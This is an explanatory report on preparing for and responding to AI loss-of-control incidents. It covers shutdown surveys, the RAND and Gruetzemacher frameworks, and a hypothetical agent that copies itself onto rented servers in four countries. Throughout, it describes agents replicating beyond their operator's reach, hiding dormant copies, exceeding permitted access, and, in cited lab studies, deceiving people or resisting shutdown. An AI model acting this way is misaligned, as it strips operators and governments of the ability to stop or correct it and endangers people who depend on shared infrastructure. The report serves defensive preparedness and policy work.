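The best figures on stopping AI come from a 2026 poll of more than 3,400 people by ISACA, an association for IT auditors, security staff and related professions. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% said their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* puts the share with any such process at 20%. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* adds that 39% didn't know whether their organisation had one, and 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident.

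In a March preview of the same poll, ISACA (2026) reported that 32% of respondents believed they could halt an AI system within an hour. Only 12% regularly test a process for halting one, so at least a fifth of respondents believed this without regular testing at their organisation. An hour would also be too slow for the purchasing agent, which would have made 60 payments by then. Among European respondents, ISACA found that 21% thought they could halt a system within half an hour.

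ISACA sells AI training and credentials, so it benefits from showing a gap. Respondents also answered as individuals, and an auditor who doesn't know how long a halt takes may have a colleague who does. The true share of organisations with a tested process could therefore be higher than 12%, though probably not high enough to be reassuring.

Official UK statistics are better evidence on incident response plans in general. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), with fieldwork from August to December 2025, found that 25% of businesses had a formal plan, ranging from 21% of the smallest to 76% of large ones. About 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI. Of these, 24% had security practices to manage its risks, or only about 7% of all businesses.

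Commercial surveys of security managers find that plans are much more common. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* reports on a 2026 survey of 600 senior decision-makers by Sygnia, an incident response firm. It found that 99% had a formal plan, but 73% would not be fully ready to carry it out if a major attack came the next day. The 99% doesn't really conflict with the UK's 25%, because most businesses are too small to employ anyone Sygnia would have surveyed.

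There is less evidence on recovery from agent failures. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports on an April survey of IT and security leaders by Keepit, which sells data backup. It found that 32% tested their recovery plans monthly and 52% had doubts about whether the plans covered AI agents. The doubts about coverage are more worrying, because monthly testing is a demanding standard.

### Whether rehearsal improves the response

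No study seems to have shown that rehearsal improves the response to a real incident, with or without AI. In their 2024 review, Vykopal and colleagues found 140 papers on tabletop exercises and selected 14 for close reading. Six of the 14 evaluated the exercise itself, but none of the six reported using a specific research method.

More recently, *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and Horák, 2026) drew 24 lessons from 25 exercises with 743 participants in university courses and other events. These lessons should help people run better exercises, but they can't show how the participants would handle a real incident. The study by Borchers and colleagues has the same limit, since it predicted success only within the exercise.

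The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) might eventually provide better evidence, because it follows the same organisations over several years and is intended to link their practices to the outcomes of later incidents. Its fifth round covered 521 businesses and 273 charities. Of the organisations that had a harmful incident before their first interview, 34% reported only harmless ones at the second. This may be because they had become better at responding or because the later incidents were milder. Organisations also tended to improve their security after a harmful incident, so a simple comparison could make good preparation look like a cause of incidents.

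A live stop test doesn't need this kind of evidence, because it shows directly whether the control works. The case for tabletop exercises depends more on judgement, but they are cheap. Six people for two hours at $100 an hour each cost $1,200, much less than one of the purchasing agent's payments.

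## When the operator cannot regain control

Every step in the purchasing agent's playbook depends on something the company controls or on a bank's cooperation. If copies of an agent are running on machines that the company doesn't own and can't find, most of those steps won't work. No such case seems to be publicly known, but researchers and a few governments have started to plan for one.

### Two definitions of loss of control

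*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In July 2025, RAND, a US research organisation, published a broader definition in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025): human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

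The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't meet the international definition. It arguably meets RAND's, because oversight failed for weeks, although people could disagree about whether the consequences were potentially catastrophic. RAND's definition applies earlier in an incident, so it is better for deciding when to raise the alarm, while the international definition is better for deciding when an operator's own plan is no longer enough.

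During an incident, though, nobody can be sure that regaining control is impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which responders could apply at the time by asking whether staff can name a step that they or their suppliers could take to end the agent's activity. If they can, they have an ordinary control incident. If they can't, they should call for outside help while they keep looking.

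The amount of harm an agent has done is a poor guide to whether its operator can regain control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from the research group Apollo Research that rates loss of control by how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to stop. Its three degrees are mild and easy to stop, severe and easy to stop, and severe and hard to stop. It has no degree for a case that is mild but hard to stop, such as a copy of an agent that sits on a stranger's server and does very little. The best time to act is probably while the copy is still doing little, because it hasn't yet caused much damage.

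### Where an ordinary plan stops working

An ordinary plan assumes the operator owns the systems involved or has a contract with whoever does. In July, OpenAI could stop its agents because their models ran on its computers. If the agents had copied a model's weights to somebody else's server, OpenAI would have had to find the server and persuade its owner to act.

The plan also assumes the operator can withdraw the agent's access. The operator can cancel credentials it issued, but only other organisations can cancel passwords the agent stole from them or close accounts it opened with them, and nobody can revoke a copied set of weights. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient.

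Restoring a clean state also becomes harder. A backup can repair the operator's own data but not other people's machines, and a copy of the agent that survives on one of those machines could break in again.

Finally, the operator can't declare the incident closed. The purchasing company could close its incident after a search found no sub-agents or scheduled jobs, but nobody can finish that search without knowing which machines to include. The operator can only report that its own part is over, and a government would probably have to decide when everyone else can stand down.

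The operator can still help, and its plan can cover how in a page. The operator should keep its own containment in place, give the authorities a list of every system the agent reached, and preserve the exact model and logs so that others can recognise copies. It should also name one person to deal with the authorities, and a deputy.

### What RAND found missing

Somani and colleagues found that detection depends mainly on developers testing their own models before release and monitoring them afterwards, with little independent checking. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and anyone can modify an open-weight model and run it unobserved. Governments and developers also had not agreed on a list of warning signs.

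The next problem was escalation, because developers' safety frameworks differed and there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The events at OpenAI a year later support this part of the analysis, since the staff who saw forbidden activity in late May seem to have had no rule for escalating it.

RAND recommends that AI developers write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment. It says governments should track computing resources, consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. It also recommends that developers and governments agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that they coordinate across borders.

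Some of this has since begun, including the US state reporting laws and the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from February 2026, offers warning indicators and a severity scale. At level 5 of that scale, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. A government that waited for level 5 would respond too late, so any threshold for an emergency response should be lower.

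*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a developer first make a documented case that its system doesn't endanger national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, even if it did no harm. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most. The agency would then coordinate emergency containment if necessary. A weakened claim is a good trigger for notification, but 24 hours is a long time. In July, agents gained administrator-level access about 24 hours after they first took Hugging Face's data.

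### Gruetzemacher's framework

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026), from Wichita State University, gives the most detailed plan for what happens next. It adopts the international definition and separates response, or action during an incident, from resilience, which people have to build beforehand.

The framework first separates cases where regaining control is impossible from those where it is only extremely costly. A response plan can't help with the impossible cases, so Gruetzemacher would use resilience to prevent them. The framework then divides the remaining cases into accidental and adversarial. In an accidental case, people lose control because of how systems interact, for example when many agents react to one another faster than humans can follow. In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately works against human control.

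Accidental cases call for circuit-breakers, which trip automatically and are easy to reset, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If the circuit-breaker itself fails, the system should disconnect by default. Adversarial cases call for escalation, in which people authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have checked that the threat is gone. The measures also depend on how much disruption the incident justifies:

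| Class | Disruption it justifies | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AI systems used against the agent |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on computing power | Division or shutdown of networks, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
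| 2 | Widespread shutdowns, probably with catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries, cutting of cross-border links | Shutdown of power and production |

After containment comes what Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation, which means removing the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions. An adversarial system might have hidden dormant copies that would start again once networks returned. The surest remedy is to leave the restrictions in place or replace the affected equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage were close to existential. Restored systems should start in a limited "safe mode" while staff check them.

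Resilience also has two parts. The first is meant to make regaining control possible, though still extremely damaging, in cases where it would otherwise be impossible. It relies on safeguards that software can't override. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could keep a physical shutdown control. The second part is to make shutdowns survivable by securing supplies of food, medicine and electricity. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown when they needed one.

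The evidence behind all this is thin. Gruetzemacher cites laboratory studies in which models deceived people or resisted shutdown, but the measures rest on reasoning and analogy. An exchange can halt trading automatically because it can measure how far prices have fallen, but there is no comparable measurement for loss of control. The resilience proposals draw on RAND research into physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system couldn't get round. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences of this kind would be hard to build but would also help against people who use AI to seize power.

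Another weakness is that the choice between a circuit-breaker and escalation depends on the cause, which responders often won't know. If they mistake an adversarial system for an accident and reset quickly, they let it start again. It seems safer to keep any restriction until somebody has checked the cause, at least in Class 0, where waiting does fairly little harm. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling accidents from adversarial systems in practice is an unsolved problem and that the boundaries between classes are blurred.

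Gruetzemacher suggests that a class of measures becomes justified when an incident's damage reaches roughly the damage those measures would do. This rule also needs refining, because a shutdown can't undo past damage. It is better to compare the damage a shutdown would do with the harm it would prevent. A large shutdown also does the same damage whether or not the alarm is real, which makes the rule stricter than the one for suspending a single agent. If a shutdown would do $2 billion of damage and prevent $8 billion of harm in a real incident, it is worthwhile only if the alarm has more than a 25% chance of being real. If the two amounts are equal, leaders would have to be certain that the alarm is real.

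### One agent in four countries

Suppose a British delivery company runs an agent on an open-weight model, so no developer can switch it off. At 15:00 on a Thursday in December, staff discover that the agent has been renting servers and copying itself to them. They stop the copy on the company's own machines, but others are running in four commercial data centres.

| Location | Who can act fastest | Who might order a shutdown | What else depends on the building |
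|---|---|---|---|
| London | Hosting company | UK government, if it has the power | Text messages for 3 million phone customers |
| Frankfurt | Hosting company | German authorities | Patient records for 12 hospitals |
| Virginia | Cloud provider | US authorities | 2 million card payments a day |
| Singapore | Small hosting company with no night staff | Singapore's authorities | Nobody outside the hosting company knows |

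The best first step is for each host to suspend the accounts that the copies use. This Class 0 measure has almost no effect on other customers and needs no government order, because hosts can normally suspend an account for abuse. The hosts all need to act at once, since any surviving copy could rent more servers. That is difficult here because it is 23:00 in Singapore and nobody at the host there answers the phone. The delivery company needs a contact in Singapore, such as the national cybersecurity agency, that can wake the host's owner.

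If the hosts can't tell which accounts the copies are using, the next option is to switch off whole buildings. In Frankfurt, the hospitals might have to cancel 600 planned operations a day and treat emergency patients without their records. In Virginia, about $80 million of sales a day would be at risk, based on an average payment of $40, although some customers would pay in cash or come back later. In London, people would stop receiving text messages, including login codes, and some of those people might be hospital staff or the engineers handling the incident.

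The UK government has no direct authority over the other three buildings, and its authority in London is doubtful. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Alex Sobel MP said on 2 June that the country had no power to shut down a dangerous data centre. Ministers may be able to make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but they would have to draft them during the incident.

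Restarting is just as hard to coordinate. If each host independently has a 90% chance of finding every copy in its building, the chance that all four buildings are clean is only about 66%. The German authorities would be under pressure to restore the hospitals first, and if they did so too early, a copy in Frankfurt could spread back to the other sites.

RAND's recommendations would help with reporting and contacts, because a rehearsed procedure would include the number to call in Singapore. Tracking computing resources probably wouldn't reveal a handful of rented servers. RAND also doesn't settle whether four copies that have done little harm are an emergency.

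Gruetzemacher's framework gives a sensible order of steps, from accounts to data centres to networks, and a reason not to restart too soon. It is less helpful for determining whether the agent is resisting its operator or only looking for more computing power to plan deliveries. The framework also jumps from one data centre to much wider restrictions, because Gruetzemacher thinks an incident is unlikely to involve only two or three. Here the best choice might be to close two data centres and leave the hospitals' records running under close watch. The framework doesn't specify who would make that decision, because it leaves out international coordination.

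Officials have struggled with similar questions in exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran from spring 2025, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through systems worldwide.

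Participants disagreed about how to respond, mainly because the right response depended on who the attacker was. An attack by China would call for military preparations, while a rogue agent would call for rapid cooperation with China, and the US could hardly do both. Participants favoured some steps whatever the cause, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. In all four exercises, they questioned whether the US could shut down the machines at risk on a wide scale. They also asked for a list of what to unplug and an estimate of the side effects. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed to organise a response.

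The exercises are good evidence of what such a group would want to know, but not of how likely the scenario is, because RAND wrote the scenario. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

### Whether this planning is a distraction

Critics can reasonably call all of this speculative. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. They rated the overall evidence "weakly plausible", a judgement about the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the event. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the test, and two studies of whether AI systems can copy themselves and keep running had conflicting results. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so this caution is more persuasive than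 it would be from a sceptic.

The studies covered models released up to mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, but in July OpenAI's agents kept up an attack for days. The incident therefore weakens the argument that dangerous behaviour appears only in artificial tests. It isn't evidence that agents can survive a determined attempt to shut them down, because these agents faced no such attempt.

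Ordinary failures are already common. In July 2026, RAND listed agents that had wiped companies' code and chatbots that had given harmful advice. It also cited a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already implementing AI said they had mature governance of autonomous agents. Planning for a global shutdown takes time that could go to testing backups, and Uuk and colleagues themselves warn regulators against diverting resources from risks with better evidence.

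An emergency leaves too little time to pass a law, find the right official in another country and agree on a restart procedure. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined last-resort measures such as an internet shutdown and AI systems that would hunt the rogue one. Vermeer, who also worked on the RAND exercises, concluded that none was likely to be reliable and that acting alone at short notice would be risky. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests protocols that international bodies could activate without waiting for states to agree. One example is to extend the Financial Stability Board's existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

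This reply is convincing for cheap preparations. Contact lists, clear legal authority and a record of what depends on each data centre would also help in a fire or an ordinary cyberattack, so they take little away from other work. The reply is weaker for expensive preparations, such as a programme to make whole countries able to survive without power or networks. That programme would have to compete with other uses of the money, and protection against wars and natural disasters may be a better reason to fund it than AI.

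Shutdown powers also carry a risk, because an attacker could try to trigger them. Equipment that can switch off every data centre in a country would be an attractive target, so it should probably require a person on site to operate it.

### Plans and exercises by December 2026

Governments had considered loss of control, but none seems to have published a tested plan for an AI system that has spread across borders.

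The UK government's *Amber Book* (2025) sets out general arrangements for how central government manages emergencies. In a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, said that the technology department's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios. The public National Risk Register lists AI only as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge. Asked a week later how departments coordinate their preparations, Narayan (2026), a technology minister, said that many experts take the possibility of losing control seriously and pointed to AISI's research. Such research doesn't settle who would give orders in a crisis.

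Sobel has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create a power to shut down data centres as a last resort. According to Computer Weekly, data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. TechRound reported in May that the amendment did not have government approval. It also quoted an objection that warning signs have already been missed by the time a system needs switching off. That is a good argument for better monitoring, but a country can have both monitoring and a shutdown power. The power would also not cover data centres abroad. The University of Surrey has raised the related problem that one foreign government could end up controlling both a country's main AI systems and their replacements.

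In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the US federal government to plan for loss of control, using methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, later judged that the government's AI Action Plan was a good foundation but left gaps and open questions about who had authority. The voluntary October 2026 guidance fills some of the gaps for operators. CISA's two exercises in 2024 dealt with AI and cybersecurity. The RAND exercises included serving officials but weren't run by the government.

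China has gone further, at least in writing. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes an emergency response guide for generative AI services that a national standards committee issued in September 2025, after a 2024 draft. The guide may not fit an agent that is no longer part of anyone's service. The EU's code of practice requires developers that sign it to assess loss of control, but this is a risk management duty rather than an emergency plan.

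Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that AI companies were also privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, including public anger. These plans may help a company manage its own response, but hospitals and foreign regulators can't rely on plans they haven't seen.
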